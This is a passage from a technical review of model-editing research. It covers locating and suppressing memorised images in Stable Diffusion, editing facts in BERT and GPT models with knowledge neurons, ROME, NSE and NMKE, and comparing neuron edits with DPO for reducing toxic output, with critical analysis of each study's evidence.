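| Unedited, other images | 0% | 0–2% |

NeMo fails for a fifth of the images even with the original prompts, which readers could not see from the low median in the first study. After one search step, it already fails for 73% of the images.

The last row is an essential control, because a long enough search can make the model produce almost anything. The embedding has more adjustable numbers than the U-Net's output, which has 16,384. When Kowalczuk and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps, they obtained close copies of all 100 ordinary photographs they tried, none of which the model had memorised. Success alone therefore doesn't show that the model memorised an image. The evidence is the search's speed, since it needed about ten steps for memorised images and roughly 500 for others.

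For NeMo, the difference is too large to dismiss. The result for Wanda depends more on how many steps the search runs. Its reproduction rate rose from 18% after ten steps to 91% after 150, but by then the search had also reproduced 25% of the ordinary images.

### How stable the selected neurons are

If a memorised picture were stored in a few neurons, NeMo should select the same neurons for different inputs that produce it. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for embeddings that produce one memorised picture, starting from 100 random embeddings. All 100 searches succeeded, and the final embeddings were at least as scattered as the starting points. The team then ran NeMo on each final embedding and compared the selected neurons in pairs, using GAN Dissection's overlap score on lists of neurons. Two lists of five neurons with three in common would score 3/7, or 0.43.

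In the first value layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons, the average overlap was about 0.6. Prompts for entirely different pictures gave about the same figure. The overlap in the other layers exceeded 0.8, but that says little, since NeMo selected no neurons in three of the seven layers and the measure counts two empty lists as perfect agreement. (Rankings of neurons in language models can be unstable too, as the section on Gemma 4 shows.)

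Repeating the edit gives stronger evidence. The team applied NeMo, searched for new embeddings that still produced the training images, applied NeMo to those embeddings, and continued for five rounds. Each new search still recovered at least 99% of the images, so giving NeMo more embeddings did not stop the copying.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local, but their results more firmly support the narrower claim that the triggers are not local. Value neurons take only the embedding as input, so very different embeddings will tend to activate different value neurons regardless of where the picture is stored. The team also found widely varying activations in the U-Net's other layers, including its convolutions, but they measured these at the first denoising step, for a single picture. Different early activations could still lead to the same stored content later. The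 researchers acknowledge that some component they did not study closely might show signs of locality.

### Training against the triggers

Their remedy changes all the U-Net's weights. For each memorised picture, they first use a model edited with NeMo to generate substitutes that have similar content but aren't copies. They then search for embeddings that trigger the picture and train the model to produce the substitutes from those embeddings. The training also includes ordinary images with their captions, because leaving them out severely damaged image quality. The team repeats the search in each epoch to cover new triggers as the model changes.

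After five epochs, the original prompts produced no copies, and the 50-step search recovered only 2% of the pictures. The five epochs took about 2.5 hours for 112 pictures on one graphics card, while NeMo would need less than half an hour. Both methods require a list of the memorised pictures.

Fine-tuning alone does not explain the new remedy's success. Two earlier methods, ESD and Concept Ablation, fine-tune a model to forget a concept such as an artistic style. When applied to the memorised pictures, ESD left 98% recoverable and Concept Ablation left 97%. A LoRA version of the new remedy also failed, even after 50 epochs. Full training against many triggers worked. Very heavy pruning also prevented most recovery, but it made the model much worse at generating images in general. When Wanda deleted 10% of the weights instead of 1%, the search recovered only 1% of the pictures, and the Fréchet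 distance rose from 16.9 to 37.3.

Fine-tuning had mixed results against NeMo on image quality. It improved the Fréchet distance slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. On PickScore, an automatic estimate of which images people would prefer, the fine-tuned model had an average rank of 3.19 among five models (lower is better), behind NeMo at 2.97 and the unedited model at 2.61. Another epoch of training on 80,000 ordinary images improved the fine-tuned model's rank to 2.74 without bringing the copying back.

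The remedy also looks less complete under a longer search, which recovered 29% of the pictures when run for 100 steps from random starting points. Training against triggers from 100-step searches reduced this to 5%. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an attack that searches for text prompts, and it recovered nothing from the fine-tuned model. This is weak evidence for the remedy, because the same attack had also failed against NeMo and Wanda.

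### Suppression and removal

An edit suppresses an image if the model stops producing it on known inputs, and removes it if the model no longer stores the information needed to produce it. Nobody can test every input, so removal has to be tested indirectly. One reasonable test is whether it has become as hard to make the model produce the image as it is for an image the model never memorised.

By this standard, NeMo suppresses copying but doesn't remove the pictures. The fine-tuned model passes at 50 steps. At 100 steps, its rate is 29%, well above the 8% for ordinary images, while the version trained against longer searches passes with 5%. The starting points differed, so the comparison is approximate. The same doubt applies to the backdoor repairs in the previous section, because Sun and colleagues tested only a reconstructed trigger.

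Whether suppression is enough depends on what access people have to the model. Users of an online service can usually enter only text, and the failed text attack suggests that they would find few ways around NeMo's edit, apart from the fifth of cases it misses anyway. Anyone who downloads the weights can supply any embedding, but searching for one that reproduces a training picture requires that picture as the target, so the search can't reveal a picture the searcher has never seen. It can still provide evidence that a particular picture was in the training data, which matters to an artist in a copyright dispute or to someone who has asked a company to delete their data under European privacy law.

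### Later work

Researchers still pursue local edits. *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) reports that pruning a small part of a model greatly reduces the risk of copyrighted output. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) targets attention heads, which are larger units than neurons, and suppresses memorisation by projection, which removes chosen directions from a vector. Editing a few heads could work even where editing a few neurons fails, but showing that it removes memorised images would require testing it with a search like the one NeMo failed.

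Other recent studies look outside the U-Net's weights for the cause of memorisation, or a way to prevent it. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points to the text encoder's output as the cause. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) steers each generation away from the memorised image and towards a safe target. In *TACO*, Gu, Wang and Wang (2026) locate memorisation in regions of the image instead of parts of the network, so that a correction can leave the rest of the image unchanged. The last two methods act during generation, so they don't remove anything from the model.

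Newer models also copy less, which makes the dispute harder to settle. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, only 32 of the same 500 prompts produced images with a similarity above 0.30 on Stable Diffusion 3, and that cutoff is much looser than the usual 0.7. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the decline to training data with fewer duplicates. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, where they found 32 clearly memorised images. NeMo reduced copying from the original prompts to 6%, but the search recovered every image. Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, remains the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts, so most of the evidence on both sides comes from it.

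## Changing facts through knowledge neurons

Language models also retain facts from their training text, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. If each fact depended on a few neurons, an engineer could correct an outdated fact or delete a private one by editing those neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues tested this idea on BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence. They called the neurons that help the model express a particular fact "knowledge neurons".

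The version of BERT that Dai and colleagues used has 12 MLP blocks of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in all. Given "The capital of Ireland is __", it assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank. Dai and colleagues estimated how much each neuron's activation at the position of the blank contributed to the probability of "Dublin".

### Integrated gradients

Gradient times activation, the score described in the first section, uses the slope only at the neuron's actual activation. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope between zero and that activation. Let h be the neuron's activation on the prompt, and let P(z) be the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets that activation to z. Then

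score = h · ∫₀¹ P′(αh) dα

where P′ is the rate at which P changes with the activation. As α rises from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the slope at 20 evenly spaced points:

score ≈ h · (1/20) · [P′(h/20) + P′(2h/20) + … + P′(h)]

The neuron from the first section's worked example shows the difference. Its activation was 3, and setting it to zero lowered the probability of word A from 0.75 to 0.27, a drop of 0.48. The slope at an activation of 3 is 0.131, so gradient times activation gives a drop of only 0.39. Averaging the slopes at activations of 1, 2 and 3 (0.171, 0.168 and 0.131) and multiplying by 3 gives 0.47. Using 20 points instead of three gives 0.48.

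This agreement is no coincidence, because integrating a slope gives back the total change. If only one neuron varies, its score is simply the effect of zeroing it, and zeroing it directly would be quicker. The method saves time only when it handles many neurons at once. The formula in the paper varies one neuron at a time, but Dai and colleagues report that a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds, which is far too short for 36,864 separate integrals. Their code presumably scales all the neurons in a layer together. The scores in a layer then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, and one neuron's score is only an estimate of what zeroing that neuron would do. (The section on Llama 3.1 8B uses a different attribution method, RelP.)

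### Filtering by paraphrase

A neuron with a high score may have little to do with the fact. It might respond to the phrase "the capital of", for example, or help with grammar. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in several ways, on the assumption that different wordings share the fact but not the irrelevant neurons. Their procedure was:

1. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
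2. Keep only those that pass this test for more than 70% of the prompts.
3. Raise or lower the 70% in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

They applied the method to 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's place of birth, with an average of between eight and nine wordings per relation. The method selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Its third step guarantees a small number, so this is not a discovery about BERT.

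Two facts about different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts about the same relation shared 1.23. So a fact typically shared nearly a third of its neurons with another fact of the same kind, and those neurons may have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, even facts about different relations shared 1.92 neurons out of about four.

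They also collected new sentences from the web. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned the subject and the answer (with the answer blanked out), but only 0.019 on sentences that mentioned the subject alone. The neurons for Dublin responded most to sentences calling it Ireland's capital and least to sentences that mentioned both places without saying so. These sentences were held out, but the test measured only what activates the neurons and didn't cover the effects of editing them.

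### How the edits changed BERT's answers

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing the neurons with the highest activations lowered the probability by only 1.47%, so the attribution method found more influential neurons. These are relative changes, so if "Dublin" starts with a probability of 0.60, a 29% drop leaves it at 0.43, which may still make it the top answer. Dai and colleagues don't mention using separate prompts for this test, so they probably reused the prompts they had used to select the neurons.

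To replace a fact, they changed the neurons' output weights. Let t and t′ be the embeddings of the old and new answers, meaning the vectors that represent those words in the model. For each chosen neuron, the new output weights were

v′ = v − t + 8t′

After the edit, the neuron, when active, pushes against the old answer and, much more strongly, towards the new one. Before editing, the method excludes any neuron shared by 10% or more of the facts about the same relation, to protect other facts.

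In a test on ten facts per relation, the new answer became the top prediction 34.4% of the time, and the old answer stopped being the top prediction 48.5% of the time. Making the same edit to an equal number of random neurons produced rates of 0% and 4.7%. The choice of neurons therefore mattered, but about two in three edits failed to make the new answer the top prediction. Dai and colleagues report that the edits did little harm to other facts.

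They also tried to erase whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their output weights to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the typical probability the model assigns to the right answer.

| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
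|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage was fairly selective, but the experiment shows partial suppression, in the terms of the previous section, rather than "erasing". BERT gave the correct birthplaces and occupations very low probabilities even before the edit, and the typical probability of the correct citizenship fell only from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 38. The experiment also had no random control.

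### ROME: a rank-one change to a whole matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME edits a fact by changing the whole output matrix of one MLP block rather than individual neurons. They tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

They used causal tracing to decide which block to edit. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stopped it from predicting "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state, and measured how much the probability of the answer recovered. Across 1,000 facts, restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, and the MLP blocks accounted for most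 of it. Dai and colleagues had found their neurons in the top layers, but they had looked only at the position of the blank.

ROME treats the block's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the list of all the block's neuron activations, and the value is the block's output, Wk. Changing a fact takes three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the activations at its last token over a set of short random texts that end with the subject.
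2. Find a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer. Gradient descent adjusts this vector, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, on Wikipedia text. ROME uses gradient descent only to find v\*, so it fits the first section's narrow definition of editing without retraining.

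Suppose a block has two neurons and the subject gives them activations of 2 and 1. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first neuron is usually the more active. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1), and the divisor is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The subject receives the full correction, v\* − Wk\*. Another input with activations of 2 and 0 receives (0.5 × 2)/2 = half of it. Without C, it would receive four-fifths, because the update would depend more on a neuron that is active on most text. If an engineer instead added a fixed vector to the first neuron's output weights, the edit would change the block's output equally for both inputs. A real block has thousands of neurons, so ROME can separate inputs much more finely than an edit to a few neurons can.

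The knowledge-neuron update is also a rank-one change within each layer, because it adds the same vector to the output weights of every chosen neuron. The edits differ in which vector they add and what determines its size.

| Edit | Vector added to the block's output | Its size on a given input |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling neuron n | (a − 1)·v_n | Neuron n's activation |
| Knowledge-neuron update | 8t′ − t | Sum of the chosen neurons' activations |
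| ROME | Λ | Weighted sum of all the neurons' activations |

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. In the table, "efficacy" is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. "Paraphrases" is the same percentage for reworded prompts. "Neighbours" is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability, as it should. The score is the harmonic mean of all three.

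| Method on GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Editing knowledge neurons was barely better than doing nothing, gaining 6.5 points of efficacy and losing 5.2 points on neighbours. Fine-tuning one layer always made the model give the new answer, but often for similar subjects as well. Dai and colleagues designed their method for BERT, so better settings for GPT-2 XL might have helped, but they would have had to close a very large gap.

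Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from the more cautious kind of fine-tuning. They more often found ROME's text consistent with the new fact, but they also found it somewhat less fluent, a drawback that the scores above don't capture.

### Facts or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", meaning which words tend to appear together. They dispute the implication in the name "knowledge neuron" that such a neuron holds a fact.

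Researchers applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", the plural noun requires "those" rather than "that". The search found a singular neuron in BERT for "this" and "that", and a plural neuron for "these" and "those". It selected the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that".

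Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less probable. These words had not been used to find the neuron, so its function is fairly general. But zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often before plurals but can grammatically precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. The neurons for grammar and for facts were also in the same layers and equally easy to isolate, so the researchers suspect that the same mechanism handles both.

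The grammar result shows that the search will find neurons for anything its prompts have in common, so a successful search is weak evidence that the model stores knowledge in those neurons. The neurons found for facts may still be related to those facts.

Niu and colleagues also point out that the edits are weak. Zeroing the number neurons reversed BERT's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2% of cases. They cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which the knowledge-neuron method succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of factual edits, depending on the model and dataset. The weak effects could mean that the rest of the model determines the output, as Niu and colleagues believe, or that other neurons carry the same information and compensate for the loss. A later section discusses the second possibility.

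ROME's edits are much stronger, but they often fail to carry over to related questions. After an edit that changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues found the same problem in larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. ROME succeeded on at least 96% of the edited prompts but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

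The reversal test is rather harsh, because Rome is the capital of Italy and the edit did not contradict that. Meng and colleagues had also acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in one direction only. The synonym failures matter more in practice, because anyone who corrects a model's advice about toothache will expect the correction to cover tooth pain. Whether the stored patterns count as knowledge is partly a question of definition, but one can measure how far an edit carries over to other wordings.

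### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Both Dai's and Meng's teams first looked for where the model stores a fact, then edited there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact helps with editing it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's MLP blocks contributed to each fact. They then applied ROME at nine different layers and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

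The tracing results barely predicted edit success, though they should have if location mattered. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. It achieved an average of 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. It is surprising, though, that ROME can override a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of it. Probably the vector it writes into the stream is strong enough to outweigh the old answer, wherever that comes from. Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods,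 models and measures of success. When they changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, the tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

The finding applies less directly to neuron edits, because Hase and colleagues compared layers, not single neurons. ROME can also write any vector the edit requires, whereas scaling a neuron that plays no part in a fact won't change that fact. Even for updates that rewrite output weights, the choice of neurons mattered in BERT, where editing random ones never produced the new answer. But the finding does show that changing a fact by editing a component doesn't prove the model stored the fact there.

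### Thousands of edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date requires many edits, and the side effects of weight edits accumulate. Two later methods try to limit these effects by restricting each weight edit to selected neurons. Both build on successors of ROME. One successor, MEMIT, spreads its edits over several layers and can make many at once. Another, AlphaEdit, also tries to confine each update to directions that leave existing associations unchanged.

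*Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called NSE. For each batch of facts, NSE ranks the neurons by the absolute size of their activations, selects the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, and updates only the output weights of those neurons. It computes the target values with the original, unedited model ("weights rewinding") so that errors from earlier edits don't affect later targets. It also repeats the update for facts that weren't successfully edited the first time.

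The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, using the same three measures as before. Each of the last two rows shows NSE with one part removed.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| NSE | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 |
| NSE updating all neurons | 96.0 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
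| NSE without weights rewinding | 98.9 | 91.2 | 76.6 |

NSE greatly outperformed ROME and MEMIT, but selecting neurons contributed almost nothing to this. Updating all the neurons lowered the paraphrase result by 1.3 points and left the other results nearly unchanged. The differences were also small on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Weights rewinding had a much larger effect. It protected neighbouring facts but made the edits carry over less well to paraphrases. NSE without rewinding still did far better than MEMIT, so something else must also have helped. It may have helped that NSE adds each batch of edited facts to the associations that later updates are meant to preserve, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this feature separately.

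Liu, Sun and colleagues proposed a more elaborate selection method, NMKE, in *Edit Less, Achieve More* (NeurIPS 2025). It scores each neuron by amplifying the neuron's contribution to the stream, converting the result directly into vocabulary probabilities, and measuring how much more probable the target word becomes. It then looks for "knowledge-general" neurons, which have a positive score on many prompts, and "knowledge-specific" neurons, which have a very high score on at least one. NMKE keeps more neurons of each kind when the scores are spread more evenly. It then computes an update with AlphaEdit's procedure and applies it only to the neurons it kept.

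Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time, using the question-answering dataset ZsRE. Each cell below gives three scores from 0 to 1: success on the edited question, success on a paraphrase of it, and preservation of the answer to an unrelated question.

| Number of edits | AlphaEdit | NMKE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 / 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.95 / 0.85 / 0.77 |
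| 2,000 | 0.32 / 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.85 / 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.74 / 0.59 |

For a handful of edits, AlphaEdit's whole-layer update works slightly better than NMKE. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit no longer works, while NMKE still does. The original knowledge-neuron method had a 14% success rate after ten edits and 0% after 500. After 5,000 edits, the NMKE model scored 53% on the MMLU exam, compared with 27% for AlphaEdit, which is close to guessing. NMKE's edits also damaged the model, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 64% after 3,000 edits to 40% after 5,000.

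NMKE's advantage over AlphaEdit depends heavily on the model. After 2,000 edits on GPT-2 XL, NMKE succeeded on 90% of the edited questions and AlphaEdit on 89%, and AlphaEdit did slightly better on paraphrases. On Qwen2.5-7B, NMKE succeeded on 96% of the edited questions and AlphaEdit on 92%. The advantage also depends on batch size. When Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B four facts at a time, AlphaEdit's success rate after 2,000 edits was 68%, up from 32%, compared with 90% for NMKE.

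NMKE is also much less selective than its description as "sparse" suggests. The paper's memory statistics list about 6,000 to 7,300 active neurons in each of the five edited layers. If these are the neurons NMKE keeps, it updates nearly half of each layer's 14,336 neurons, whereas Dai and colleagues changed about four in all of BERT.

The label "knowledge-general" is doubtful as well. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the ten highest-scoring general neurons cut accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.17%, and the edited model printed brackets and corrupted symbols. The questions have four options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge of biology would still get about 25% by guessing. The model seems to need these neurons to produce a sensible answer on any subject.

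It is unclear how much the choice of neurons contributes to NMKE's results, because Liu and colleagues don't report a control with equally many random neurons. They tried updating only the neurons that met both criteria, and then only those that met exactly one. These two sets don't overlap, yet updating them gave success rates of 75% and 85% after 2,000 edits, both far above AlphaEdit's 32%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing fewer neurons, whichever neurons they are.

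Neither paper compares NSE with NMKE, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test against AlphaEdit, so the results don't show which method is better. Neither method solves the problem of related facts. For example, after an edit changes who a company's chief executive is, the model's answer about how many chief executives the company has had should still be consistent. Liu and colleagues give this example but leave the problem to future work.

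## Neuron edits and fine-tuning for reducing toxic text

Unlike a single fact, toxicity is a tendency that can appear in anything a model writes. Developers usually reduce it by fine-tuning, so it is a good test case for comparing neuron edits with training. If fine-tuning works by suppressing a few neurons that promote toxic text, an engineer could suppress those neurons directly and skip the training.

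Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this idea on a common training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each reply, it computes r, the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the model and its probability under a frozen copy of the original. Gradient descent then lowers the loss −log σ(β·(r_preferred − r_rejected)), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, so that the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. (The section on Gemma 4 covers preference training against repetition.)

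### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They trained each model on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then had it continue 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. The classifier Detoxify scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic.

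To find the toxic neurons, Yang and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a weight and adds up the results. The probe used the stream after the last layer to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments, and it correctly classified at least 91% of comments not used in training. The probe's weights form a vector w, which serves as a "toxic direction" in the stream. The researchers then selected the 256 neurons whose output weights had the highest cosine similarity with w. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) They also tried a smaller set containing only neurons whose output weights clearly promote toxic words.

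In the original model, they fixed these neurons' activations at their average values from the DPO-trained model and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced.

| Neurons changed | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most aligned with w | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Those promoting toxic words | 19.7% (59 neurons) | 2.0% (7) | 0.4% (3) | 0.6% (14) |

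Toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the effect, but they are still unusually influential. In Llama 3.1 8B, 256 of the 458,752 MLP neurons (0.06%) produce 3.1% of the effect.

The share attributed to toxic neurons depends on the method of measurement. In two shorter accounts of the same question, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes 31.8% of the reduction to these neurons after ablating them, while *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* attributes 4.9%, based on projections onto a probe. Both figures leave most of the reduction unexplained.

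### Small shifts across the network

DPO hardly changed any neuron's output weights, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their old values. But small weight changes across the model shifted activations throughout it, by an average of between 0.66% (Llama) and 16.71% (Mistral). Between 52% and 58% of neurons then pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed it more, but the total reduction was larger than the total increase.

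A neuron contributes h·(v·w) along the toxic direction w, where h is its activation and v is its vector of output weights. In these models h can be negative, as can v·w, so there are four combinations of signs. The last column shows an edit that Yang and colleagues later based on these combinations.

| Output weights point | Activation | Neuron pushes | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Towards toxicity | × 0.99 |
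| Towards toxicity | Negative | Away from it | × 1.01 |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Away from it | × 1.01 |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Towards toxicity | × 0.99 |

The older explanation covered only neurons in the top row. Yang and colleagues took the original model and fixed the neurons that DPO had moved away from toxicity, in all four groups, at their average activations after DPO. This lowered toxicity more than DPO in GPT-2 Medium (0.139 against 0.210) and Mistral (0.138 against 0.191), and slightly less than DPO in Llama and Gemma.

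The result shows that many small shifts can add up to DPO's effect. It is weaker evidence that the four groups have a special role, since every active neuron belongs to one of them. The selection also makes a positive result more likely, because it keeps the shifts that helped and drops those that hurt. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the toxic direction, and they call the shifts largely random. Random shifts of the same size, filtered the same way, might therefore lower toxicity too, but they did not run that control.

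### An edit that imitates DPO

The edit in the table doesn't need a DPO-trained model. It makes neurons that push towards toxicity 1% weaker and neurons that push away from it 1% stronger. Yang and colleagues applied it to the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe, about 250,000 neurons in Llama. This is the scaling edit described in the first section, but the number of neurons it changes is closer to that in Curvature Tuning than to the single sentiment neuron.

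They compared it with DPO and with a steering vector that subtracts a multiple of w from the stream at the last layer. Each cell below gives toxicity (lower is better), log perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better), and the overlap between the model's words and those of real Wikipedia sentences (higher is better).

| Model | Unedited | Steering vector | DPO | Neuron edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
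| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 / 3.08 / 0.193 | 0.310 / 3.19 / 0.191 | 0.210 / 3.15 / 0.195 | 0.203 / 3.08 / 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 / 1.94 / 0.225 | 0.335 / 2.72 / 0.187 | 0.241 / 2.69 / 0.221 | 0.241 / 1.96 / 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 / 4.61 / 0.231 | 0.260 / 5.52 / 0.228 | 0.245 / 5.15 / 0.228 | 0.216 / 4.56 / 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 / 1.76 / 0.221 | 0.350 / 2.23 / 0.220 | 0.191 / 2.01 / 0.223 | 0.125 / 1.77 / 0.202 |

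The abstract's claim that the edit outperforms DPO holds for toxicity in Mistral and Gemma, but the lead in GPT-2 Medium is tiny and the two methods tie in Llama. The evidence on fluency is mixed. The edit left perplexity almost unchanged, while DPO raised it in every model. But the edit reduced word overlap by 5% to 13% in every model, while DPO barely affected it. Extending the edit to 80% of neurons cut toxicity in Llama to 0.045 but reduced the overlap further.

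It is also unclear why the edit works so well. Yang and colleagues found that toxicity was higher in all four models when they changed activations by 5% in 50% of neurons than when they changed them by 1% in 55%. If toxicity falls because thousands of small changes add up, the larger changes would be expected to reduce it more. They also didn't try scaling the same number of neurons up or down at random, so some of the benefit might come from disturbing the model in general. And they appear to have chosen the 55% based on results from the test prompts, which would make the edit look slightly more effective than it is.

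A version without a probe needs no labelled data. It replaces w with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace". With 55% of neurons edited, it left toxicity higher than DPO did in every model. With 60% edited, it reduced toxicity more than DPO did in Gemma and Mistral.

### Model Surgery

The edits so far change how strongly a neuron acts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Model Surgery*, instead changed which inputs activate it. Recall that a gated neuron's activation is f(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r), where r is the normalised stream. Their method edits w_gate in three steps:

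1. Train a linear probe to recognise the unwanted behaviour from the model's hidden states. For toxicity in Llama 2 7B, the probe was right on about 90% of test comments. Let p be its toxic direction.
2. Compare p with the gate weights of all 352,256 MLP neurons and choose the 16,384 that point most nearly in the opposite direction. When the stream points towards toxicity, the gate sums of these neurons tend to be negative, so the neurons are almost silent.
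3. Add a multiple of the probe direction to each chosen neuron's gate weights: w_gate′ = w_gate + α·p. For toxicity, α was 1.08.

Suppose p is (1, 0) and a neuron's gate weights are (−1, 0.5). On toxic text with r = (2, 1), the gate sum is −1.5, which Swish turns into −0.27. The edit changes the gate weights to (0.08, 0.5), which raises the sum to 0.66 and the gate's output to 0.44. On other text with r = (0, 1), the gate sum is 0.5 both before and after the edit. The edit therefore mainly affects inputs whose r has a component along p. Wang and colleagues found that typical prompts from general benchmarks were nearly at right angles to p, which may be why the model kept most of its other abilities.

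The method doesn't use the neurons' output weights or w_in, which determines whether an open gate produces a positive or negative activation. It isn't obvious why activating neurons that are usually inactive on toxic text should push the stream away from toxicity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully worked out the underlying principles.

The edit changes 67 million parameters (16,384 neurons with 4,096 gate weights each), about 1% of the model. It adds the same vector to every chosen neuron, so it is less flexible than changing each parameter independently. The table compares the edit with two kinds of training. The toxicity columns give the percentage of toxic output on two sets of prompts. The "general score" is the average of four benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, exam questions and question answering in several languages.

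| Method on Llama 2 7B | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | General score | Perplexity | Time |
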